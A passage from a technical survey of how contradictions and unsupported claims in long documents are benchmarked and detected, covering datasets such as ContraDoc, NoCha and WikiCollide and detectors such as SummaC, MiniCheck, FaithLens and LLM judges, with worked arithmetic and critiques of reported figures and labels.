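- Evidence precision: |*E* ∩ *Ê*| / |*Ê*|, the share of quoted sentences that are in *E*.
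- Evidence recall: |*E* ∩ *Ê*| / |*E*|, the share of the sentences in *E* that the detector quotes.

A document that the detector fails to flag scores zero on all three. So the average hit rate over all contradictory documents is the detector's recall multiplied by its hit rate on the documents it flags. For GPT-4o, this is 0.763 × 0.703 = 0.536, the 54% in the table. Li and colleagues had measured only hits, so a detector could get a perfect hit rate by quoting the entire document, which evidence precision penalises.

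But ContraDoc's labels can make a detector's evidence seem less precise than it is. They mark only the inserted sentence as evidence, although showing a contradiction takes at least one other statement, unless the inserted sentence contradicts itself. A detector that quotes exactly the two conflicting sentences therefore gets an evidence precision of 50%. GPT-4o's 35% on the documents it correctly flagged should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%.

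Tan and colleagues also tried to get models to find more of the evidence, with a method called redact-and-retry. The model reads the document and quotes the sentences it considers contradictory. A program deletes those sentences and prompts the model again, until it finds nothing more. The model then reviews all the quotations and keeps the ones that still seem inconsistent. The repeated readings raised GPT-4o's hit rate from 54% to 63%, but also raised the number of sentences it quoted per document from 2.1 to 6.4. The review reduced that number to 2.3 and the hit rate to 57%. The method doesn't reduce false alarms, because the verdict still comes from the first reading. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its answer unless it was very confident reduced false alarms from 40% to 14% of consistent documents, but also reduced recall from 76% to 67%. The same request reduced Llama 3.2's recall from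 62% to 27%.

To test documents with more than one inserted sentence, the researchers joined ContraDoc's contradictory documents in pairs, making 224 documents with two insertions each. When asked once per document, GPT-4o never quoted both insertions. This is partly because the researchers asked whether the document contained "any" self-contradictions and for "mutually contradictory sentences", so a model could reasonably stop after one conflict. Redact-and-retry found both insertions in 35% of the documents, but after the final review discarded many findings, both remained in only 5%. The joined documents also average 76 sentences, while the consistent ones average about 37, so a program could separate the two groups fairly well by counting sentences.

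### Generated documents and plot holes

Contracts and company policies are often confidential, so *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) uses generated ones. A language model wrote 50 legal-style documents about an invented aerospace company, Aerodyne Systems. Each document had to include an important, specific statement early on, so that there would be something to contradict.

To create a contradiction within one document, a model selects a statement, writes one or two sentences that directly conflict with it, and rewrites the document to include them, ideally far from the original statement. For a contradiction between documents, the model puts the new sentences in a second document. The types of contradiction are based on what lawyers look for, such as conflicting deadlines, reversed policies and different issuing authorities. The researchers give the example of one clause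 that requires 30 days' notice for termination and another that requires 90.

Reviewers rated the documents 4.2 out of 5 for fluency, 4.5 for coherence and 3.5 for resemblance to authentic legal texts. They noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases. The generator also produced unplanned conflicts, particularly between dates, so labelling only the planned ones would have missed some real contradictions. Mantravadi and colleagues therefore ran three detectors, pooled all the sentence pairs that any of them flagged, added the planned contradictions and had people label the pool.

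This makes the detectors' measured recall too high, because any unplanned contradiction that all three missed is not in the pool. The best detector combined a small NLI model with GPT-4o and reached a measured F1 of 0.90 on pairs within a document and 0.71 on pairs across documents. The NLI model alone found 82% of the contradictions within documents, but only 37% of its flags were correct.

In fiction, an inserted contradiction is a plot hole, an event that breaks the story's own rules or conflicts with what happened earlier. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) describes an algorithm that inserts plot holes into human-written stories. People then filter the results. The leading models of the time struggled to find the plot holes however much reasoning they did, and they did significantly worse on longer stories. Detectors flagged plot holes at least 50% more often in model-written summaries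 than in the human originals, and at least twice as often in model-written stories. Some of these extra flags may be false alarms.

### True and false claims about one novel

Researchers can also write claims about a book instead of altering it. To build the NoCha dataset, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues hired people who had recently read new novels (*One Thousand and One Pairs*, 2024). Each reader wrote a true claim about the characters or events, then a false one about the same thing, so that the two contradicted each other. For about 30% of the pairs, a language model supplied one claim and the reader wrote the other. The readers also explained why each false claim was false.

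The finished dataset has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books and cost $3,330. Of these books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, too recently for the models to know them well from training. The books average 127,000 tokens, and the longest has 336,000. A model receives the whole book and one claim from a pair, and must say whether the claim is true. It judges the other claim separately and gets credit only if both answers are right.

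To see why this defeats guessing, suppose that a model ignores the book and answers "true" with probability *p*. It gets a pair right if it answers "true" to the true claim and "false" to the false one, so its chance of success is

*p*(1 − *p*) ≤ 0.25

with the maximum at *p* = 0.5. A model that always answers "true" gets half of the individual claims right but none of the pairs. This also explains how a model can do worse than chance. One that answered "true" 96% of the time regardless of the book would get 3.8% of pairs right, and the weakest model in the study got 3.9%. Pairing gives no protection if the false claims simply sound less plausible, however, because a model could then reject them without consulting the book.

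In mid-2024, the best model was GPT-4o, which judged both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. If its errors on the two claims were independent, it would have judged about 75% of individual claims correctly. Claude 3 Opus reached 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, while every model with publicly available weights scored below the 25% expected from guessing. These models are now more than two years old. The comparison was imperfect because GPT-4o could only judge claims about books that fitted into its context window, and the two Gemini models refused to answer in about 48% of cases. On the 354 pairs that all the commercial models judged, GPT-4o still led with 58.2%.

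For 121 of the pairs, Karpinska and colleagues had readers record how much of the book someone needs to check a claim. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of these pairs, 40% needed a longer passage, and 48% required reasoning over the whole book. The commercial models averaged 60% on pairs that needed only a sentence or two and 42% on those that needed the whole book. The models often gave inaccurate explanations even when their verdicts were right.

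Other people who had read the same books checked 152 of the claims and agreed with 148 of the labels, or 97%. People are evidently good at this task when they have just read the book and know exactly which claim to check. The method needs a steady supply of new books, because any novel may eventually enter training data. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the dataset private, partly for this reason and partly because the books are under copyright.

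### Contradictions that nobody planted

Inserted contradictions have known locations, but they may not resemble the mistakes that writers make. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for existing contradictions in Wikipedia. Their system, CLAIRE, takes a fact from an article and searches the rest of Wikipedia for passages that conflict with it. A language model reads the results, looks up anything it needs to distinguish people with similar names or understand technical terms, and searches again. It then scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1.

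Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 were inconsistent, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers describe 3.3% as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions. Their summary's "at least 3.3%" is slightly too strong, though, because the sampling error means the true figure could be as low as 1.6%. Even 1.6% would mean about 38 million inconsistent facts in the whole encyclopedia.

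These conflicts matter for other datasets, because researchers often use Wikipedia as the standard of truth. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims that annotators have labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of its supported claims conflict with another passage in the encyclopedia. One of these claims is that François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the creation of the title to 1492. The label therefore depends on whether the annotator finds the supporting article or the table first.

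Random sampling finds few contradictions for the effort, so to build their dataset, WikiCollide, the researchers started with 89,300 facts from important articles and used a language model to keep those most likely to have a conflict. People then checked 955 of them and judged 331 to be inconsistent. Of these conflicts, 55% were between numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a year. Such contradictions are hard to find because the year 1514 looks fine until the reader sees 1515 somewhere else. The best automatic system reached an AUROC of 0.751 on the test set.

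A contradiction could enter WikiCollide only if the initial search turned up a possible conflict, and the annotators then worked from the passages CLAIRE had found. The dataset may therefore be missing the hardest contradictions, and CLAIRE, which was also the best system in the test, may have had an advantage. A "consistent" label means that annotators reviewed about 21 passages on average and found no conflict, so some of these facts may contradict articles the annotators didn't read.

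### Conflicts that depend on conditions and questions

Two statements that seem to contradict each other may both be true under different circumstances. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In its main example, one study reports that a laboratory threshold of 2 mg/L correctly identifies bacteria susceptible to the antibiotic colistin in Greek intensive care units. Another reports that the same threshold misclassifies 30% of resistant bacteria in Thailand. *BioDivergence* attributes the conflict to differences in place, bacterial strain and laboratory method. A simpler explanation may be that the first finding concerns susceptible bacteria and the second resistant ones. A test can recognise nearly all susceptible bacteria and still miss many resistant ones.

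BioDivergence separates direct contradictions, where studies disagree under the same conditions, from contextual ones, where a difference in conditions can explain the disagreement. It lists 13 conditions that may differ, including the patients, dose, study date and definition of the outcome. The researchers extracted about 528,000 claims from biomedical abstracts, selected pairs on similar subjects that seemed to disagree, and had a language model label them. In one test set of 2,500 pairs, the model labelled 676 as contextual contradictions and only 7 as direct ones.

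The labels can't establish that nearly all conflicts between medical studies are only apparent, because they come from a small model with 7 billion parameters and no experts checked them. The guidelines also favour the contextual label whenever a difference in conditions is explicit. When the researchers had another small model relabel 1,000 pairs without the abstracts, its labels matched the originals for 64% of pairs, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.20, and it labelled far more pairs as direct contradictions. Hossain and colleagues warn against reading the figures as estimates for the literature.

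They also found a serious flaw in their original train-test split. 94% of the test pairs included an abstract that also appeared in the training data, so a model could do well by remembering articles. When they put all the pairs from connected articles on the same side of the split, their trained model's F1 on contextual contradictions fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Other datasets that take many claims from each document could have the same problem.

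The label can also depend on what the reader wants to know. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sentences, "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park". A standard dataset labels them as contradictory, but they agree if the question is "Where is Jack?" Similarly, the summary of the inquiry report agrees with page 12 that the engineers replaced the valve, and conflicts with the report only over when they did so relative to the fire.

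Two long documents about the same subject usually agree on some points and differ on others. One pair in the dataset consists of a Wikipedia biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty and a biography written by a language model. They agree on his profession but give different dates of birth, so labelling the pair requires knowing which point is being compared. Canby and colleagues therefore have an average of 28 questions for each pair of biographies, each with its own label. When they removed the questions, the average balanced accuracy of five models on the biographies fell from 80% to 59%.

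Some labels in this dataset are doubtful for other reasons. In one pair, one writer says they would withdraw money from a failing bank and another says they probably wouldn't. The pair is labelled a contradiction, but both writers may be describing their own intentions truthfully.

### Errors that remain in the labels

Human checking is the usual safeguard, but it works much better for some labels than for others. Li and colleagues cite psychological research, including Otero and Kintsch's *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), showing that people struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, particularly when the conflicting statements are far apart. In ContraDoc's own test, human readers also missed most of the contradictions. Each of 150 documents went to one person, who had not seen it before and had no highlighted sentences to help. The readers flagged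 27 of the 75 contradictory documents and quoted the inserted sentence in 20, while GPT-4 flagged 30 and quoted the sentence in 26. The readers also wrongly flagged 10 of the 75 consistent documents, compared with 7 for GPT-4. The differences between the readers and GPT-4 are small for a test of this size.

Annotators do well when someone else has already located the conflict. In *LegalWiz*, two annotators judging individual pairs of sentences gave the same label about 95% of the time. A "contradiction" label therefore deserves more trust than a "no contradiction" label, which is right only if people missed no contradictions anywhere in the text.

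When annotators miss a contradiction that a detector finds, it is counted as a false alarm, so the detector's measured precision is too low. The error is larger for detectors that are better at finding contradictions people miss. Suppose that 20 of the 90 false alarms in the earlier table of 1,000 claims were real contradictions that the annotators had overlooked. The detector's true precision would then be 100 out of 170, or 59%, instead of 47%.

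Wrong labels also limit how high a detector can score. Canby and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert four older datasets to their format, then labelled 150 of the examples themselves without looking at the existing labels. They agreed with 94% of the labels in the best dataset and 76% in the worst. On the worst, a detector that was always right would appear to be right about 76% of the time. That estimate comes from only 33 examples, so the true limit could be quite a bit higher or lower.

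Another weakness of inserted sentences is that a detector may recognise them by their style. A sentence written by GPT-4 in the middle of a newspaper article may stand out even if its content is plausible. Mantravadi and colleagues told their model to avoid words such as "however", "may" and "sometimes" in the contradictory sentences, so that these would be direct and hard to explain away. A detector could then use their unusually confident tone as a clue.

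The filters catch only some of this. *LegalWiz* allows an insertion to raise a document's perplexity by about 5%. Perplexity is an average over all the tokens, so one strange sentence has little effect on it. In a document of 30 equally long sentences, if the other 29 stay the same, the words of the inserted sentence can be about a quarter as probable as the rest and still pass. ContraDoc is far stricter and allows perplexity to rise by only 0.01 to 0.03 in absolute terms, but even a highly predictable sentence can differ from its surroundings in tone or vocabulary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their insertions don't always resemble the mistakes people make.

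A control can help show whether a detector compared the two statements or reacted to the inserted one alone. Deleting the original statement and keeping the inserted one removes the contradiction, provided that no other passage conflicts with the inserted statement. A detector that had compared the two should now report no contradiction. If it still flags the inserted statement, it was probably reacting to that statement alone.

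## How detectors compare a claim with a long document

A detector checks the summary of the inquiry report in several steps, and later steps cannot recover a contradiction that an earlier one loses. Most detectors split the model's output into claims, make each claim readable on its own, and either cut the context into chunks or search it for relevant passages. They then score the claim against each passage, aggregate the scores and compare the result with a threshold. Some designs merge several of these steps into one model.

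### Preparing the claims

A sentence often makes several claims, and a detector that gives the whole sentence one verdict may miss a false one. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small fact-checking models, gives an example from a summary of a discussion about airlines. The summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. That sentence makes four claims, two about the airlines and two about the experts. The expert in the discussion rejected only labour problems as an excuse, so the claim that experts disagree about the weather is false.

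Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can also remove the part that the document contradicts. A program might split "The engineers had already replaced the valve when the fire broke out" into "The engineers replaced the valve" and "A fire broke out". The inquiry report supports both claims and contradicts only the order of events, so the detector misses the contradiction. A good split includes the order of events as a separate claim.

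The next step, decontextualisation, adds the information a claim needs from the sentences around it. If the summary had said "They had already replaced it by then", the detector would need to name the engineers, the valve and the fire. When GPT-4 did this for the MiniCheck paper, it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each of seven datasets.

Neither step improved accuracy much in their tests. Splitting raised GPT-4's average by 0.3 percentage points and rewriting didn't change it, while the best MiniCheck model got slightly worse with both. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with ten detectors, including newer ones, and no detector's average changed by more than 0.5 points. A capable model can apparently do both steps implicitly when the claim is one sentence and the context is short. But a detector that searches a long document still needs the rewriting,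 because searching for words like "it" and "then" won't find the relevant passage.

Splitting text into separate facts also requires many comparisons. *MiniCheck* cites a count of 26 to 41 facts in a typical biography of 110 to 150 words, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

### Cutting or searching the context

Many of the models that score a claim against a passage can read only 512 tokens at once, slightly less than a page of the inquiry report. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) recommends splitting any context that is too long for the model into segments, then either retrieving the relevant segments before classifying the claim or reranking them.

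HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, instead divides the document at five scales, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, so each claim needs at most 31 comparisons however long the document is. The smallest chunks grow with the document, and for a 300-page report they are about 19 pages, or 10,000 tokens, each. Pages 12 and 241 fall in different halves of the report, so the only chunk that contains both is the whole report.

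A detector could use a search to retrieve both pages, join them and score the claim against the joined text, which would contain both dates. But a search based on similarity to the claim could easily rank page 241 too low, because that page has nothing about the valve and hundreds of pages in the report mention the fire.

### The sentence matrix

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard method of scoring and aggregating in *SummaC*. They wanted to use NLI models to check summaries, but the models were trained on pairs of sentences and often failed on whole documents. In one example, a model given a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary at once assigned a probability of 0.91 that the document implied the summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

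Their solution was to compare every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. For document sentence *i* and claim *j*, the NLI model returns a probability *E*ᵢⱼ that the sentence implies the claim, a probability *C*ᵢⱼ that it contradicts the claim, and a third probability that it does neither. (SummaC treats each summary sentence as one claim.) With *N* claims, the simple version of the method computes

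support for claim *j*: *s*ⱼ = maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

score of the summary = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ *s*ⱼ

The maximum picks out the document sentence that supports the claim best. For the example above, the values of *E*ᵢⱼ were:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
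| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The summary's score is the mean of the last row, 0.67. Without the third claim it would be 0.985.

Averaging the support scores of all claims is a poor way to find one false claim in a long output. If 19 claims score 0.98 and the twentieth scores 0.04, the mean is still 0.93. The faithfulness score in RAGAS, a toolkit that *GSAR* (2026) describes, has the same weakness. It is the share of statements that an LLM judge considers supported, which would be 95% in this example. Using the lowest score instead of the mean makes the false claim visible, but then one faulty comparison can give an accurate summary a low score.

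Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses the whole distribution of scores for each claim instead of only the maximum. It had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets of news summaries, compared with 72.1% for the simple formula and 69.4% for the best earlier method. Both versions checked over 430 articles a minute on one graphics processor, but the articles in the speed test averaged only 33 sentences.

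How much it helped to split the text into sentences depended on the NLI model's training data. With a model trained on MNLI, a standard dataset, the simple formula scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentences. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a newer dataset, it scored 72.1% on both. So at least some of the trouble with whole documents came from the training data rather than the length of the text.

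SummaC's score measures support. To look for contradictions instead, a detector can flag claim *j* if

maxᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ > *t*

where *t* is a threshold and *i* runs over sentences or larger chunks. Laban and colleagues tried their trained version with different combinations of the three probabilities. Support alone gave 74.4% and contradiction alone 72.5%, and with two other NLI models the combination of both was slightly better than support alone. These experiments can't show how well the method distinguishes a contradicted claim from an unsupported one, because the benchmark gives both the label "inconsistent".

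The two rules can also give different results for the same claim. If page 12 dates the repair to 3 May and page 50 dates it to 5 May, then page 12 strongly supports the claim that it happened on 3 May, and page 50 strongly contradicts it. A detector that computes only support passes the claim and misses the conflict.

### The valve claim in the matrix

Suppose that the detector cuts the inquiry report into pages and scores the claim that the engineers had already replaced the valve when the fire broke out. A good NLI model might return these probabilities:

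| Text | Implies the claim | Contradicts it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 12 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| Page 241 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Both pages joined | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The detector computes only the first two rows. Both are correct, because neither page alone shows whether the claim is true. If the other 298 pages are irrelevant and score no higher, the largest probability of contradiction is 0.04, and the detector passes the claim. Lowering the threshold below 0.04 would catch this claim but also flag many sound ones, especially in a long document, where each extra page is another chance for a mistakenly high score.

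The support rule does flag the false claim, because the largest probability of support is 0.10. But it would also flag the true claim that the engineers replaced the valve after the fire had started, because no single page implies that either. It flags both claims because the evidence is split across two pages, regardless of which event came first.

No method of aggregating the scores fixes this, because the scores for page 12 and page 241 no longer contain the dates that need to be compared. The detector has to combine the passages before it scores the claim, or pass on more information from each passage than a score.

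Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset, while MiniCheck's developers used 0.5 throughout so that their models would work on new material without adjustment. Adjusting the threshold doesn't turn a measure of support into a measure of truth or contradiction, however. Valjakka and colleagues used labels of factual correctness to test a large NLI model that measures support for an answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the model wrongly flagged 155 of the 166 sound answers by Llama 3. At the best possible threshold, 0.01, it still wrongly flagged 62 and also missed 32 hallucinations.

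### Small trained fact-checkers

MiniCheck replaces the general NLI model with one trained to combine sentences. It takes a passage and a claim and returns a score for whether the passage supports the claim. Its developers needed training examples in which no single sentence was enough, so they had GPT-4 construct them:

1. Split a human-written claim into its facts.
2. For each fact, write two sentences that support it only in combination.
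3. Write a short document that includes all these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. Write the document again with one of the sentences missing. If GPT-4 confirms that what remains no longer implies the fact, the new document doesn't support the claim.

For the inquiry report, step 2 would produce one sentence with the date of the repair and one with the date of the fire. Such examples train the skill needed to check the valve claim, but the constructed documents average only 189 words, or half a page. A second method deleted sentences from real documents. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing NLI dataset.

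Deleting a sentence leaves a claim unsupported but doesn't contradict it. The only contradictions in the training data came from the NLI dataset, and the developers relabelled those as "unsupported" too, so MiniCheck doesn't distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones. They explain that contradictions are rare in LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark they assembled from ten datasets of human-labelled claims. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a one-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, gives the same reason for leaving out the label "refutes". Merging the two labels is sensible for finding any kind of error, but it means that neither the models nor the benchmark can show how well small checkers recognise contradictions.

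On LLM-AggreFact, the best of the original MiniCheck models had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost about 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't require a model to combine evidence from widely separated passages or from several documents.

The accuracy also doesn't carry over to every kind of text. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that looks for factual errors in peer reviews by checking the statements behind each comment against the paper under review. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model as its verifier, the system's AUROC was about 0.60, not far above chance (0.50). The general-purpose verifier that MiniCheck replaced did only a little better, so the task itself is hard. Reviewers often complain that something is missing from a paper, and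 a checker trained to find supporting passages has little text it can use to check such a complaint.

Later fact-checkers have mostly tried to improve the training data. FactCG (2025) uses an LLM to build training examples with longer chains of facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents ClearCheck, which is trained on examples that need several steps of reasoning and which can write out its own reasoning before answering. On HoVer, a set of claims that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ClearCheck has an F1 of 80.3%, compared with 74.9% for the larger MiniCheck. HoVer is the closest of these tests to the valve claim, though it gives the model the relevant passages.

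### Learning to combine the chunks

A detector can keep more information about each chunk than a score, then compare the chunks in a later layer. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector, built around BERT-style encoders, which turn a text of up to 512 tokens into lists of numbers. The model splits both the document and the summary into chunks and encodes each one separately. An attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate one part of its input to another, then compares all the encoded chunks. A final layer uses the result to produce a single verdict on the whole summary.

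The saving comes from not relating every token to every other. An ordinary encoder compares *n*² pairs of tokens in a text of *n* tokens. With *k* chunks of *c* tokens each, the chunked model compares

*k* × *c*² + *k*²

pairs, where the first term is for tokens within each chunk and the second is for the chunks themselves. For the 160,000 tokens of the inquiry report and chunks of 512, this is about 82 million instead of 25.6 billion. In principle the second layer could connect page 12 with page 241. It would succeed only if the encoder had kept the date of the repair in its representation of page 12, without knowing that the date would matter.

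To train and test the model, the researchers adapted BookSum, a collection of book chapters with summaries by experts. The chapters average 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. In about half the summaries, they had GPT-4o either add a sentence with invented information or rewrite a sentence so that it contradicted the original. The dataset has 5,653 training examples and 950 test examples. The researchers knew which type of change each altered summary contained, but they gave all of them the same label, so this detector doesn't separate contradicted from unsupported claims either.

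The new model had a reported balanced accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4o-mini reading the whole chapter. RefChecker, which uses a language model to extract the claims from a summary and check each one, scored only 54.0% with GPT-4o-mini. This is some evidence that splitting a summary into claims can reduce accuracy when the context is long. The new model processed about 19 examples a second, while GPT-4o-mini processed fewer than one.

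These accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with others in the same paper. The model has 73.2% recall and 54.5% precision on a test set where 52% of the summaries contain an inserted error. It therefore caught about 362 of the 494 altered summaries and wrongly flagged about 302 of the 456 unaltered ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 54%, not 67%. The two sets of figures may come from different thresholds, but at the threshold that gives 54.5% precision, the model is barely better than flagging every summary.

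Nobody checked the dataset's labels by reading the chapters, because that would have taken too long. The researchers instead relied on perplexity, which fell slightly from 18.52 to 18.26 after GPT-4o's changes, and took this as a sign of quality. But the drop could also mean that GPT-4o's sentences are more predictable than the experts' prose around them, which a trained detector could use as a clue. Two other encoders trained on the same data did no better than chance, so any such clue isn't obvious.

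### Reading the whole document at once

*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends an encoder to read 32,000 tokens at once, so the document isn't split into chunks. The encoder is trained to label every token of a model's answer as supported or not. Its input is the document, followed by the user's question and the answer. A user can then see which words are doubtful instead of getting one verdict for the whole answer. However, the labels don't distinguish phrases that contradict the document from those that merely lack support.

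Enlarging the window was not enough, because an encoder trained on long documents can learn to ignore distant text. Encoders are usually trained to predict hidden words, and the nearby words are often enough to do this. The researchers therefore chose words that appeared in both halves of a text and hid them in the second half, so that the first half would help the encoder predict them. They also penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most in the original encoder.

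One test of the new detector used 337 stories, articles and government reports averaging 17,500 tokens. A language model wrote the responses to be checked, half of them with inserted errors. The new detector had a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50, which implies a precision of about 0.46. A detector limited to 8,000 tokens, which could not read 95% of the documents in full, had a recall of 0.06. On RAGTruth, a benchmark whose longest document has 2,632 tokens, an existing 8,000-token detector found the unsupported words somewhat better than the new one, with an F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.53.

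The short detector had a recall of 0.06, which means that it passed nearly everything. The researchers attribute this to evidence outside its input, but that can't be the whole explanation. A detector that looks for support and can't find it should flag too much, which would raise its recall. This detector may flag a claim only when it finds a mismatch in the text it receives, or the truncation may have affected its input in some other way.

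The design's main advantage is speed. The detector takes about 63 milliseconds to process a text of 24,000 tokens. Stopping at layer 16 of 22 cuts this to 47 milliseconds while keeping 97% of its F1 on the validation data. But the window of 32,000 tokens holds only a fifth of the inquiry report, whose pages 12 and 241 are about 122,000 tokens apart. Even within the window, the encoder relates distant passages poorly. In a separate task that involved predicting a word from an earlier passage, it was reliable up to a distance of about 2,000 tokens and did poorly beyond 4,000.

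### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no special training, and the largest context windows can hold the entire inquiry report. Like the NLI models in the sentence matrix, the judge can separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones, because the prompt can ask it to label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It may not apply these labels correctly, and Valjakka and colleagues found that when the prompt is vague, the model chooses which rule to apply.

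Seo and colleagues gave each of 12 language models nine worked examples in the prompt, and 11 of the models improved. OpenAI's o1 with examples performed best overall, ahead of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. If a summary of the inquiry report contains 40 claims and the judge rereads the report for each one, it processes 6.4 million tokens. Putting all 40 claims in one prompt reduces that to slightly more than 160,000, but then the judge has to find the evidence for every claim at once.

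FaithLens is an 8-billion-parameter model meant to judge claims as well as a large model while costing less to run. It takes a document and a claim and returns a verdict with a written explanation. Si and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, write reasoning and explanations for examples from public datasets. They discarded examples where DeepSeek-V3.2 got the label wrong, where the explanation didn't make the correct label more predictable, or where the example did little to help with other kinds of material. They trained FaithLens on the remaining examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict, and use of the required format.

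They compared it with other detectors on 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for all other claims. AlignScore is a checker that predates MiniCheck.

| Detector | Parameters | Training examples | Average of 12 tasks | HoVer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6% | 73.3% |
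| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7% | 74.9% |
| o3 | not published | general model | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | not published | general model | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4% | 82.9% |

FaithLens beats GPT-5.2 by 0.3 points on average, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 tasks and FaithLens on four, with a tie on HoVer. Its lead comes largely from two datasets, one of very short news summaries and one of meeting summaries. With about 1,200 test examples, 0.3 points is roughly four verdicts, so it is safer to call the two models equal. That is still impressive for a model that costs 10 cents to run on those examples, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

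*FaithLens* defines a hallucination as a claim that contradicts the document, misinterprets it or can't be verified from it, and gives all three the same label. Its explanations may mention a contradiction, but Si and colleagues didn't score them on that. They say they kept to two labels because existing datasets have no common set of finer categories.

Combining several judges can also improve accuracy, but doesn't always. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that breaks a claim into parts and checks each part with more than one independent model. It reports a balanced accuracy of 76.5% on the LLM-AggreFact dataset of full-length news articles, compared with 70.1% for the next best system. But in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on a difficult set of summaries, while a majority vote among o3-mini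 and three weaker models had 80.2%. A vote removes errors that the judges make independently, but it also lets weak judges outvote a strong one.

### Detectors that read attention or activations

Some detectors use a model's internal activity instead of reading the text separately. They can measure how much attention the model paid to the document while writing a sentence, on the theory that a sentence with little connection to the source is more likely to be invented. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) tested this on medical summaries. For the model Qwen3-8B, the attention measure had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.70 for a simple measure of sentence similarity. For a second model, the two methods were about equal, at 0.77 and 0.76. The labels came from Claude Opus 4.6, not from people, and grouped partly supported passages with unsupported ones. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for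 Long-Context Prompts* (2026) instead has a model read a passage, a question and an answer, and compares its activations at the last token with those for stored examples. This separated good from bad answers almost perfectly for texts of up to 256 tokens and reached an AUROC of 0.85 for texts of up to 1,000, but got weaker beyond that. The last token's activations apparently retain less about each passage as the text grows. Methods like these also need access to a model's internals, so they can't be used on models that companies offer only as an online service, as *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) points out. They score how doubtful an answer looks but don't identify which passage, if any, it contradicts.

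### Disagreement with people and between detectors

All the accuracy figures above assume that the human labels are right. Seo and colleagues tested this on 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, whose labels were either "attributable" to a document or not. They had four strong language models of early 2025 judge each claim, and in 40% of cases at least one of the four disagreed with the human label. Three further LLM judges then examined the reasoning behind the dissenting verdicts, and 344 cases passed all three. When the researchers went through these by hand, they concluded that:

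- the original label was wrong in 117 cases
- the case was ambiguous in 159
- the language model was wrong in 68

At least 6.7% of the labels were wrong and another 9.1% were debatable. The researchers found these cases difficult too. Each took them about four minutes, and they agreed with each other on only 52% in the first round.

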